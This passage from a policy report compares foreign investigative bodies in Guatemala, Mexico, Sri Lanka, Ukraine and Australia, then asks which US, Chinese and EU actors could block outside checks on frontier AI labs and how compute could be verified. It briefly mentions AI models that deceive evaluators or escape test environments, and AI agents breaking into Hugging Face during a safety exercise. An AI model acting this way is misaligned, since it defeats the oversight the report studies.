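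CICIG kept a right of access to the army. Its staff could enter any state building without notice, including military ones, interview soldiers and consult military archives. These powers were subject to the constitution, which left room for arguments about official secrets. The Constitutional Court approved the new design in May 2007, and Congress ratified it in August. The court therefore seems to have cared about who prosecutes, though an earlier government had appointed the judges of 2004, which may partly explain the change.

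CICIG now depended on institutions it might have to investigate. IBI Consultants point out that it needed the state to supply trustworthy investigators, secure offices and the political will to act on its findings. Relations with the attorney general's office were poor at first. CICIG's staff thought local prosecutors were slow and too ready to close cases for political reasons. The prosecutors complained that foreigners hid information from them and ignored local procedure, and blamed this for lost cases. Cooperation improved over several years. The prosecutors learned new forensic techniques, took over CICIG's analysis unit in 2012 and began to lead joint cases. CICIG had much less success with the police.

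In 2015 Guatemalan prosecutors and the UN-backed International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) jointly investigated customs fraud, which led to about 200 arrests and the resignation of President Otto Pérez Molina. According to WOLA, a research and advocacy group in Washington, CICIG had helped file more than 120 cases implicating over 1,540 people by the time it closed, and joint investigations had produced more than 400 convictions. These totals come largely from CICIG, and they can't show how many cases Guatemalan prosecutors would have won alone.

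Most of CICIG's work concerned corruption and organised crime, so it threatened the army's wartime commanders mainly by strengthening Guatemala's prosecutors. It pushed for a more credible way of choosing the attorney general and proposed special courts with better protection for judges and witnesses. In 2012 the attorney general's office charged Efraín Ríos Montt, the general who had ruled during the worst of the killing, with genocide. Army supporters would have found it easier to dismiss the same charge as foreign interference if a foreign prosecutor had brought it.

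CICIG's mandate initially lasted two years, and the UN Secretary-General extended it four times at Guatemala's request. Then Iván Velásquez, the commission's head, and Attorney General Thelma Aldana began investigating illegal contributions to President Jimmy Morales's election campaign. In August 2017 Morales told the UN that Velásquez was exceeding his mandate and ordered him to leave the country. The Constitutional Court blocked the order. Congress twice voted to keep the president's immunity from prosecution.

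Morales could end CICIG without winning in court by letting its mandate expire. He refused to renew the mandate and barred Velásquez from entering the country, and CICIG closed on 3 September 2019. According to Latin America Reports' *Farewell to Guatemala’s anti-corruption commission*, a poll that year found that 72 per cent of Guatemalans viewed CICIG favourably, but the public had no say in the renewal. Public support was much broader for CICIG than for CICIACS, so popularity may have delayed its end.

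The army's role in expelling CICIG is less clear than the president's. Global Initiative's *Guatemala’s anti-corruption commission ordered to close by President Morales* quotes CICIG's final report, which lists military personnel among the members of illicit networks, alongside politicians, judges, lawyers and business leaders. Some officers therefore gained from CICIG's departure, but that doesn't establish that the army as an institution drove it out.

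Many of the convictions remained, but the prosecution service did not continue as CICIG had intended. NYU Rule of Law Lab's *Above the Law* reports that by December 2023 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights was warning that Guatemalan prosecutors were abusing their powers to overturn an election and keep the winners from taking office. CICIG had improved the prosecutors' technical skills but could not control who would later direct their work.

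### Mexico's missing military records

On the night of 26 September 2014, local police and other armed men attacked more than 100 trainee teachers in the Mexican city of Iguala. The students, from a college in Ayotzinapa, had commandeered buses to travel to a protest. The attackers killed at least six people, and 43 students disappeared. Amid large protests, the government agreed with the families and the Inter-American Commission to invite five foreign specialists. One was Claudia Paz y Paz, who had been Guatemala's attorney general when the country charged Ríos Montt.

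The Interdisciplinary Group of Independent Experts, or GIEI, had weaker powers than CICIG. It offered "technical assistance", which meant reading the case files and proposing lines of inquiry to Mexican prosecutors. The agreement entitled it to the government's files on the case. Its term was six months, any extension required Mexico's consent, and Mexico paid its costs.

In January 2015, before the GIEI started work, Mexico's attorney general announced what he called "the historical truth". Local police had handed the students to a drug gang, he said, and the gang had burned their bodies at a rubbish dump. Witte and Duffy recount how the GIEI and other outside specialists discredited this account. Forensic teams found no sign of a fire large enough to burn 43 bodies. Some of the students' phones had been active hours or days after the students disappeared. The GIEI examined 17 detainees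 whose testimony supported the official account, and found signs that all of them had been tortured. It also showed that federal investigators had left out a fifth bus, which may have been carrying hidden drugs or money.

The GIEI could establish all this without the army by checking the prosecutors' files, medical records, phone data and video footage against one another. It learned much less about what soldiers had known. Soldiers had watched parts of the attack, taken photographs and video, and reported over a government communications network, but the army withheld the video and the communications from key parts of the night. The experts could not question soldiers or even be present when federal prosecutors did. In April 2016 the government refused to extend their mandate, and they left.

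The experts returned in 2020 at the families' request, under a new president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador. This time the army allowed interviews. The defence ministry, SEDENA (2023), reports that it made 51 soldiers, including eight generals, available to the special prosecutor. The experts attended to confirm that he was asking the questions they had suggested. SEDENA also says it supported 96 search operations.

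The experts got less from the archives. When they asked for further records, the army, the navy and the intelligence service said these did not exist. According to Schools for Chiapas' *GIEI, the Power of Truth*, a translated opinion column, the experts did not believe this because files they had already seen showed that more existed.

Suppose an army releases messages numbered 1 to 8 and 12 to 20, and message 14 is a reply to message 10. Message 10 must have existed, but the army can still say that a clerk destroyed it in a routine clear-out, and investigators can't easily disprove this. Investigators who want to identify missing documents this way should ask for registers and indexes early, before the archivists know which papers matter.

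The GIEI's last report, in July 2023, found that the army, navy, police and intelligence agencies had known minute by minute where the students were. One of the experts, Carlos Beristain, said they had all "collaborated to make them disappear" (VOA, 2023). The army declined to comment. López Obrador defended the armed forces and said the authorities had detained 115 people over the case, including a retired general (Latin Times, *Mexico president defends armed forces*).

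The evidence that security agencies were watching the students is stronger than the evidence that all of those agencies took part in the crime. Concealment could point to guilt, but officials may also hide things for other reasons, as in the case of Iraq's palaces. An army might deny holding intercepted calls because it had no authority to intercept them, or because the calls would identify an informant. The best way to find out which explanation is right would be to let a few outsiders read the records under strict confidentiality.

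The GIEI left Mexico on 31 July 2023 because it had reached the limit of what it could investigate as technical assistance, according to a statement quoted by Aztec Reports. It had already lost its most useful domestic partner, Omar Gómez Trejo, the head of the special prosecution unit. He had resigned the year before, complaining of interference by the attorney general's office, according to Amnesty International's *Mexico* (2023). Although the experts had no power to compel anyone, they had shown that the official account was false, but they could not put the army's records in front of a judge.

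### Sri Lanka and evidence gathered from abroad

Sri Lanka's army defeated the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, a separatist movement, in 2009. Victims accused both sides of serious crimes. In 2015 the government supported a UN resolution that envisaged a Sri Lankan court that included foreign judges. It never created the court, and a later government withdrew Sri Lanka's support for the resolution.

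The UN then tried a method that didn't need Sri Lanka's permission. In 2021, the Human Rights Council, an elected body of UN member states, passed a resolution telling the UN's human rights office, OHCHR, to collect, analyse and preserve evidence of serious violations for use in future proceedings (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Sri Lanka refused to engage with the project. By 1 September 2025, the project held more than 112,000 items on an encrypted platform, according to OHCHR's *Preserving Evidence Advancing Accountability for Sri Lanka* (2025). Most of the items came from earlier UN inquiries, so the total is a poor measure of the project's own work. Victims and civil society groups supplied some of the others, and the project's staff collected the rest.

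On 6 October 2025 the Council extended the project for two years. Sri Lanka's delegation called it an "unprecedented and ad hoc expansion" of the Council's mandate (Tamil Guardian, *Sri Lanka lashes out at UN over renewed resolution on accountability*, 2025), but the resolution passed without a vote. President Morales had similarly complained that CICIG had exceeded its mandate, but he could act on his complaint because Guatemala had to request each renewal, while Sri Lanka could only register its disapproval.

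The government did not reject all accountability. OHCHR (2025) acknowledged the government's promises to deal with long-standing abuses but criticised its lack of a coherent plan. Reforms under discussion included an independent prosecutor's office. A government in this position may prefer trials that it controls, as Colombia's did, or may hope that talk of reform will bring the foreign project to an end. If it sets up a credible prosecutor's office, its willingness to ask OHCHR for evidence against army officers will show which is the case.

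Until then, the evidence can be used mainly abroad. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged other states to prosecute under universal jurisdiction, which allows national courts to try certain grave crimes wherever they happened. He also called for more sanctions on people credibly accused of gross violations, but did not ask for a referral to the International Criminal Court, according to Tamil Guardian's *UN rights chief calls for prosecutions in Sri Lanka*.

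An invented case shows what such evidence could prove. Suppose Merovian soldiers shelled a hospital, and 40 survivors now live in Tarsia. Their statements can establish when the attack happened and where the shells came from, and satellite pictures can confirm the damage. But the survivors don't know who gave the order or what he thought the building was. That information is in the artillery unit's log, which is kept in a Merovian barracks. A Tarsian court might convict a gunner who had moved to Tarsia and confessed, but it would have trouble convicting his general, even if the general visited Tarsia. Tarsia's government could still ban the general from entering or freeze his assets, because ministers can act on less proof than a criminal court requires.

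Evidence gathered abroad also overrepresents people who escaped and were willing to talk, and it may contain little that would help an accused officer. An army that wants a fair hearing therefore has a reason to open its archives, unless it expects the records to lead to its officers' conviction.

The argument for collecting evidence despite an army's resistance is that it will be harder to collect later. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Breaking the Cycle of Violence* (2024), which studied four African countries, warns against waiting for better political conditions, because witnesses die or scatter and evidence is contaminated or destroyed. It also says that trying lower- and middle-ranking offenders first can be useful when senior officials are out of reach, since these trials can build evidence for later cases against their superiors. Starting with lower ranks makes sense only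 if prosecutors intend to go further than Colombia's early trials did.

### Suspending a prison visit

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture inspects prisons, police cells and other places of detention in countries that have joined the Optional Protocol to the UN's torture convention, and so have agreed in advance to unrestricted access. If someone still refuses them entry, the inspectors can't force their way in, but they can stop the visit and publicly explain why.

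The UN's torture prevention panel suspended its visit to Ukraine on 25 May 2016, a day before it was due to end, because the security service, the SBU, had refused the team entry to several places where it suspected the SBU was holding people (*Citing obstruction, UN torture prevention panel suspends Ukraine visit*, 2016). The head of the team, Malcolm Evans, said it had heard numerous and serious allegations about detention and possible torture there. Ukraine's justice ministry said the team was refused entry in Mariupol and Kramatorsk because it included a Russian citizen.

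Both cities were close to the fighting with Russian-backed forces, so the fear of espionage was understandable, but it also gave the SBU a useful reason to refuse access if it was hiding prisoners. The SBU could have offered to admit the team without its Russian member, which would have addressed the security concern and let the rest of the inspection go ahead. The Subcommittee would have had good reason to dislike this, because a host that can exclude one inspector by nationality will probably want to exclude others.

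Human Rights House Foundation's *UN torture prevention body suspends Ukraine visit* mentions reports that members of parliament, the ombudsman and members of the government reacted badly to the SBU's refusal. The inspectors were discussing access with the government within two days. They returned on 5 September and entered the SBU sites, as the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *UN torture prevention body concludes Ukraine visit* (2016) confirms. The suspension thus restored access in 103 days, but that was also plenty of time to move any prisoners. The second visit therefore showed that the SBU would now admit inspectors, but not what they would have found in May.

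Australia is a useful comparison because the objectors had no military secrets to protect. In October 2022, New South Wales and Queensland denied inspectors from the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture full access to prisons and mental health facilities. The Subcommittee suspended its visit on 23 October. The federal government regretted the suspension, and a senior official told a UN committee the next month that it was in urgent talks with the two states, according to UN Geneva (2022). The government could not promise unrestricted access within a reasonable time, and the Subcommittee terminated the visit in February 2023.

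The two states, like Victoria, had also failed to name the domestic inspection bodies that Australia had committed to creating (*University of Technology Sydney's UN torture prevention team halts Australian visit*, 2022). The two states were therefore resisting domestic inspection as well as the visiting UN team.

Suspension puts pressure on the national government, so it should work best where that government can give orders to the officials who control access. Ukraine's leaders could overrule the SBU. Australia's federal government had signed the protocol, but the states ran the prisons. New South Wales and Queensland could therefore block access, and nobody had secured their consent before ratification. Another possible explanation for the different outcomes is that Ukraine needed foreign support in a war, so a public accusation of secret detention could do it more damage than a dispute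 over prison access did to Australia.

### What a designer can change

These bodies differed in what they could do and in who could stop them:

| Body | Its main power | Who could end its work | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIACS | To prosecute independently | Guatemala's court and congress, before it began | A basis for CICIG |
| CICIG | To investigate and join national prosecutions | Guatemala's president, by not renewing it | More than 400 convictions |
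| GIEI | To advise prosecutors and read their files | Mexico's government, or the experts themselves | A refuted official account |
| OHCHR's Sri Lanka project | To collect evidence without access | The Human Rights Council | An archive for future cases |
| UN prison inspectors | To visit, and to suspend a visit | The inspectors, once the state has joined | Access in Ukraine, but not in two Australian states |

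CICIACS shows that independent powers to prosecute can be unobtainable. They may also be less useful than they seem to people who distrust local prosecutors, because a foreign prosecutor who files her own charges still needs local police to make arrests and local judges to hear the case. Sharing powers with Guatemalan prosecutors made CICIG lawful and gave them a stake in its success, but it also meant that CICIG had to work through people whom the next government might replace. Most countries with functioning courts would probably insist on a similar arrangement.

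The renewal rule mattered more than most of CICIG's formal powers. To expel Velásquez, Morales had to issue an order that the court could block, but he could end the mandate by not renewing it. The GIEI's first mandate ended the same way. Under a longer fixed term, both governments would have had to break an agreement openly to end the investigations when they did, but fewer governments would agree to such a term. A possible compromise is a mandate that continues unless the legislature votes to end it. This might not have saved CICIG, since Guatemala's Congress had already protected Morales twice.

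Sri Lanka's example suggests storing evidence where the host can't seize it. Investigators who are let in could send copies abroad from their first day, so that the evidence would survive if they were later expelled. Armies will object to military files leaving the country. Joint encryption, which could have protected Iran's camera recordings, would partly answer that objection, but it would also let the host block the use of the copies after an expulsion. Witness statements and forensic results are easier to export, because they contain fewer military secrets.

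Every investigative body that made progress had help from domestic allies. Courts protected Velásquez for a time, the students' families brought the GIEI back to Mexico, and Ukrainian officials criticised their own security service. Allies in office are the most useful but also the easiest to remove, as the resignation of Mexico's special prosecutor showed. A president can't dismiss families or civil society groups, although they lack the power to open archives.

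An outside body can also leave in protest, and the effect depends on what the host loses. Ukraine's government wanted the inspectors back, but the GIEI's eventual departure from Mexico freed the army from further requests for documents. Investigators should probably stay if they expect that to cause the army more trouble than leaving would, unless their presence is making a sham inquiry look credible.

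### The cases that nobody hears about

All these disputes became well known because somebody refused, so they are a poor guide to how often outside checks fail. When the Subcommittee suspended its visit to Ukraine in 2016, it had carried out more than 40 missions and had suspended only one other midway, according to Fox News' *UN panel against torture cuts short Ukraine visit*. By early 2023 it had made over 80 visits to more than 60 countries, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia's credibility on human rights at risk*. The four interrupted visits, to Azerbaijan, Rwanda, Ukraine and Australia, make up at most about 5 per cent of that total.

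Suppose that four of 80 visits are interrupted, and that newspapers report all four but only four of the rest. A reader who relies on those reports would conclude that half of all visits fail, and an official might decide that inspections are too troublesome to propose.

But 5 per cent is probably too optimistic for a country whose army is hostile. The Subcommittee visits only states that have joined the protocol, and just 81 had joined by May 2016. Governments that expected their security services to refuse had a good reason to stay out. Inspectors may also complete a visit without finding a secret cell. Some proposals fail in private and leave no public record. CICIACS is unusual because its opponents had to justify their opposition to a court.

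The same problem affects lessons about design. CICIG and the GIEI both lost renewable mandates, but these two cases are not enough to show that the renewal rule was to blame. Testing that would require comparing them with renewable missions that finished their work quietly, and with fixed-term missions that hosts obstructed from the start. Even CICIG would have counted as evidence for renewable mandates in early 2017, when Guatemala had just asked for its fourth extension.

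## Who would have to accept outside checks on frontier AI

No government seems to have asked to inspect another country's AI laboratories, so nobody has yet had to refuse. The likely objectors can be inferred only from their powers and their statements on related matters, such as testing by their own government, chip exports and warnings about accidents. The United States and China matter most because their companies build most of the leading models.

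### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue under the next US administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames this mainly on how the channel was staffed, since the generalist diplomats and White House officials who ran it lacked the technical capacity to assess frontier models and had no authority over them.

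The current US-China dialogue on AI grew out of trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in September 2026, which China's commerce ministry described as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had settled on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but Chinese statements kept to "artificial intelligence".

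Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these topics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

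It is unclear whether the November round took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no announcement of a meeting seems to have appeared by 4 December. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

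### Notification is not inspection

An incident channel carries only what the sending government knows and chooses to pass on. Suppose ten serious incidents happen in Merovia in a year. The companies notice eight and report six to their government, which tells Tarsia about three. Tarsia can't distinguish this from a year with only three incidents, all of them reported. An inspector with access to the companies' records might find the other five incidents the companies noticed.

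Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be a break-in to websites in either country by an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models already broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the channel could help Beijing learn that nobody had ordered an attack, but it would not entitle Chinese investigators to see the logs that proved this.

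Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because incident notices help only after something has gone wrong. Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposed, would be a start. But if Merovia tells Tarsia how it tests models, Tarsia still doesn't know whether Merovia tested a particular model or what it found.

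The US and Chinese militaries already meet to discuss crises and accidents. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to review how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). These talks don't require either navy to let the other aboard its ships, so they are weak evidence that the two militaries would accept inspectors.

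### Who could refuse in the United States

The US government's main expertise in testing frontier models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license models or block their release. Asia Society reports that the agreements have strengthened the case for a much larger budget, because the centre now has to test systems that cost billions of dollars to train. CAISI also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations.

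An executive order that month gave the security agencies a larger role. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, so that agencies can test whether the models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Giving this access is also voluntary. The benchmark used to decide which models are covered is classified, because publishing it could reveal how the United States conducts cyber operations. Asia Society expects the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, to insist on a major role in these assessments.

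The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, looking for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. So at least one company has found a way to give a security institution access to its models. But such tests make foreign access harder, because a company that takes part in them holds its government's secrets as well as its own, and the agency that ran them has a new reason to object when a foreigner asks to see the results.

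Export controls are another obstacle. In 2026 the Commerce Department used them to bar "foreign nationals" from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared that foreign adversaries might jailbreak it (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). Such a ban would also cover foreign evaluators, whose job includes trying to jailbreak models. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, would therefore have to make an exception to its own rules before they could test the model.

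President Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has been friendlier to audits that companies accept voluntarily. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented the accord as a way for the companies to police themselves. It is not legally enforceable, and the auditors would presumably be other American firms. An accounting scandal shows what an auditor can miss when its client pays it, but the audits could still get companies into the habit of keeping records that a later inspector would need.

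The companies have offered more than the government requires. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedded evaluators with continuing access to the training of new models. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that such an evaluator could test, while a model was still in development, whether it had crossed an agreed danger threshold.

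An embedded evaluator resembles the American inspectors who lived at the gates of Votkinsk, but works inside the building. More importantly, a treaty gave those inspectors the right to stay, whereas a company can end its own pledge. Amodei's essay also called for blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights. Two leading companies have said they want outsiders in their laboratories, but they may not admit Chinese ones.

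Congress could block an agreement on its own. A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and a lesser agreement would probably still need a law giving foreign inspectors a right of entry. Congress has taken no position on such inspections. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, testified at a congressional hearing about smuggling on 3 December that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled. Legislators who hold such hearings would probably oppose letting Chinese officials into American data centres, but they might welcome a count of the chips in Chinese data centres.

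### Who could refuse in China

China has more binding rules on AI than the United States. Its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, and let regulators inspect a company's training data, how it labelled that data, and its algorithms. Some companies must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also controls online content, runs the filing system.

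The dangers that worry AI safety researchers appear mostly in non-binding guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 from China's national cybersecurity standards committee. It mentions models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. Zhao notes that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right of access. The binding rules don't give them one either, although a Chinese company can expect its own regulator to examine how it trained a model.

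A foreign evaluator would face further legal restrictions in China. The state secrets law restricts what anyone may show to foreigners, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret. The counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security even if they are unclassified. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency, and it must pass a security assessment before exporting data that the state considers important. An evaluator who copied training logs to a laptop without written permission could be committing a crime, and so could the engineer who gave her the logs.

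This risk may be growing. On 30 November three American departments warned companies that new Chinese regulations could endanger firms that try to verify their supply chains, and that managers might face limits on entering or leaving China, according to Sky News Arabia. China's commerce ministry replied that the rules were defensive and aimed at no particular country, and that law-abiding businesses had nothing to worry about (HK01). Whoever is right, foreign evaluators would need a law or a published decision that protects them by name, because an invitation from the company would not be enough.

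Only the Chinese Communist Party's leadership could arrange foreign access. The foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate, but Asia Society notes that neither can direct the army, the security services or the economic planners. It points instead to officials such as Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the party commissions for national security and for cyberspace. Any proposal for foreign access would have to reach someone at that level, and the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army could each advise against it through their own channels. Neither has commented publicly on foreign evaluators.

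In Shenzhen, Xi called on China and the United States to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). He could mean this and still refuse every inspection. When a reporter asked in September about American calls to slow frontier development, the foreign ministry's spokesman objected to "threat narratives" but took no position on any particular method of slowing down.

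Some Chinese researchers argue that properly assessing an AI system's safety requires access to the system. Asia Society observes that people in Washington easily take this as a request for American technology. China also has no direct counterpart to CAISI. Foreigners sometimes treat the China AI Safety and Development Association as one, but it is a network of universities and institutes that does no testing itself, although some of its members do. If the two governments agreed to exchange test results, it isn't clear who in Beijing would have the authority to send them.

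### The map so far

The table separates what each actor has stated from what can only be inferred from its interests and powers.

| Veto holder | How it could stop a foreign check | Stated position | Inferred position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Refuse to sign, or withdraw | Against global regulation; for voluntary audits | Might accept narrow checks if China faces them too |
| NSA and other US intelligence agencies | Classify tests and results | None on foreign access | Opposed to foreigners near classified tests |
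| US Commerce Department | Withhold export permission | Supports voluntary testing by its own centre | Case-by-case exceptions at most |
| US Congress | Reject a treaty or pass no law | None | Hostile to Chinese inspectors, less so to neutral ones |
| American AI companies | Decline access or go to court | Anthropic and OpenAI favour embedded evaluators | Opposed to evaluators tied to a rival state |
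| Chinese Party leadership | Refuse to sign, or withdraw | For coordination on risks | Undecided, and wary while chip controls are growing |
| Ministry of State Security and the army | Declare sites or data secret | None | Opposed |
| CAC | Block data transfers | Inspects companies itself | Wants to remain the only inspector |
| National People's Congress | Decline to ratify | None | Follows the leadership |
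| Chinese AI companies | Delay, or withhold records | None comparable to the American pledges | Follow the government, and fear losing trade secrets |

Most of the entries in the row for security institutions are guesses, and refusals by these institutions have mattered most in arms control. Someone planning a check should try to replace the guesses by asking, privately and early, what each agency could not tolerate.

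### Europe's power to evaluate models

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to examine private companies' models, including those of foreign companies. Neither the United States nor China has offered a foreign body such a right. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market to check whether a company is obeying the law or to investigate serious risks. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

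American and Chinese companies submit to checks under the EU AI Act because they want European customers, and their countries' militaries did not have to consent. This approach would probably fail if the EU tried to inspect military work, but the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. It also largely leaves research and testing alone until a model goes on the market. Suppose an American company sells a model to European banks and adapts a copy for exclusively military use by the Pentagon. The European Commission could evaluate the banks' version but not the Pentagon's. If the company kept its most capable model for its own researchers, the Commission might have no power over that either.

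Europe's example therefore shows that companies will accept foreign evaluation in exchange for access to a market, but not that security institutions would, because the law was deliberately written not to require it of them.

### What differs from a missile plant

Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a plant in Utah that worked for the Pentagon, which had considerable influence over the plant's owner. Frontier models belong to companies that also sell to the public. A government that signs an agreement on their behalf must compel or persuade them, and in the United States a company could demand a warrant, as the owners of chemical plants can. Private ownership may also help. The chemical industry's support made the Chemical Weapons Convention easier to ratify, and AI companies that already admit evaluators would lose little if their competitors had to do the same.

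Weights are also much easier to move than missiles. A model with two trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a phone and can be copied over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. An inspector who watches a missile being cut up knows that it is gone, but watching a file being deleted doesn't show whether other copies exist. Continuity of knowledge would therefore be nearly impossible to maintain for weights, which is one reason proposals for verifying AI tend to concentrate on chips and training runs. Easy copying also makes espionage more dangerous, because a spy who steals weights needs only enough chips to run them, whereas building a warhead from a stolen design still requires plutonium.

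When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model without permission, just as satellites can photograph missile silos without permission. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their strongest models, so American evaluators can study them freely. Chinese evaluators can't do the same with the leading American models, whose weights are secret. Published weights still don't show how a company trained the model or what it has kept back, and the developer can't withdraw them once people have downloaded them.

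Aircraft factories were hard to inspect because civilian and military work was difficult to tell apart and closely integrated. AI has the same problem, since both kinds of work may share the same computers. An adversary could learn when an intelligence agency was busy even from a log that recorded only who used a data centre, and not what they did there.

If Huang is right about smuggling, an inventory of the chips in Chinese data centres could also reveal that some got there in breach of American law. The owners of those chips would have reason to keep inspectors out even if every training run were declared and harmless. An agreement could address this by promising that nothing found during an inspection would be used as evidence of an earlier offence, as the British and Irish governments did for the IRA's rifles. American officials who enforce the chip controls would strongly oppose this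 promise, adding to the opposition in Washington.

### How likely is acceptance?

There are reasons for optimism about outside checks. American companies have let one security agency test their models and have invited outsiders to watch training, so outside access to their laboratories is no longer unthinkable. Both governments have named some of the same dangers, and neither wants a third party to use AI to build a biological or nuclear weapon. Asia Society thinks this may be the easiest subject for exchanging technical information. If Kreps and colleagues are right about hawks, a president known for rejecting regulation might also be well placed to persuade sceptics to accept a limited check.

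The rivalry over chips is the best argument against expecting China and the United States to accept outside checks. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Beijing has threatened countermeasures and proposed its own export controls on AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and can be used for hacking. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and he suspects that the relationship can bear little more than the modest results of September. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a warm summit that produced no major breakthrough. A Chinese official therefore has to consider whether an American who wants to count China's chips is enforcing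 a safety agreement or planning the next embargo.

The history of arms control gives each side some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the INF Treaty's inspections while they were still enemies, but only after they had narrowed the proposed inspections to what each could tolerate and Soviet politicians had stopped deferring to their generals. Nothing similar has happened yet with AI. The people now discussing it come mainly from economic ministries, and no public statement suggests that either country's security agencies have agreed to anything beyond receiving a warning.

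Chinese evaluators seem very unlikely to work inside American laboratories in the next few years, or American evaluators inside Chinese ones. More plausibly, each government would have its own evaluators test its companies' models and would share limited results with the other. Each would still have to trust the other's evaluators. Checking only the number of chips in declared data centres and how heavily they are used would require less of that trust and would keep foreigners away from the model weights. Whether this could work depends on how much a machine can prove about a training run without revealing what the run produced.

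## Technical means of checking frontier AI without exposing secrets

Governments haven't agreed on what "developing AI safely" would look like inside a data centre, so an inspector can't check whether a country is doing it. Before engineers can design a method of verification, negotiators have to reduce that aim to narrower claims that an inspector can check, for example that nobody carried out an undeclared training run above a certain size, or that a particular model passed a particular test before its release.

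### Turning an aim into a claim

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aims to prevent the premature development of AI far more capable than humans, which MIRI warns would probably kill everyone (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would limit training compute, measured in FLOP, and the parties would check these limits by tracking chips and how they are used.

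A country could obey such a limit and still build what the treaty was meant to prevent, if better algorithms let it do more with the same number of operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, treats this as a separate problem, because even perfect verification of a technical rule doesn't establish that the rule achieves its purpose.

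They divide the checking into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work was what the operator said it was, and that there was no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

Adding up chip time connects the two tasks. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a Merovian data centre has 10,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A run at the limit would take about 6.9 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The data centre has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors can confirm how 90 per cent of them were used, the remaining 2.4 million aren't enough for a forbidden run. But after 300 days the unconfirmed time adds up to 7.2 million chip-hours, which is enough. Inspectors therefore have to keep a running total of unexplained time instead of resetting it every few months.

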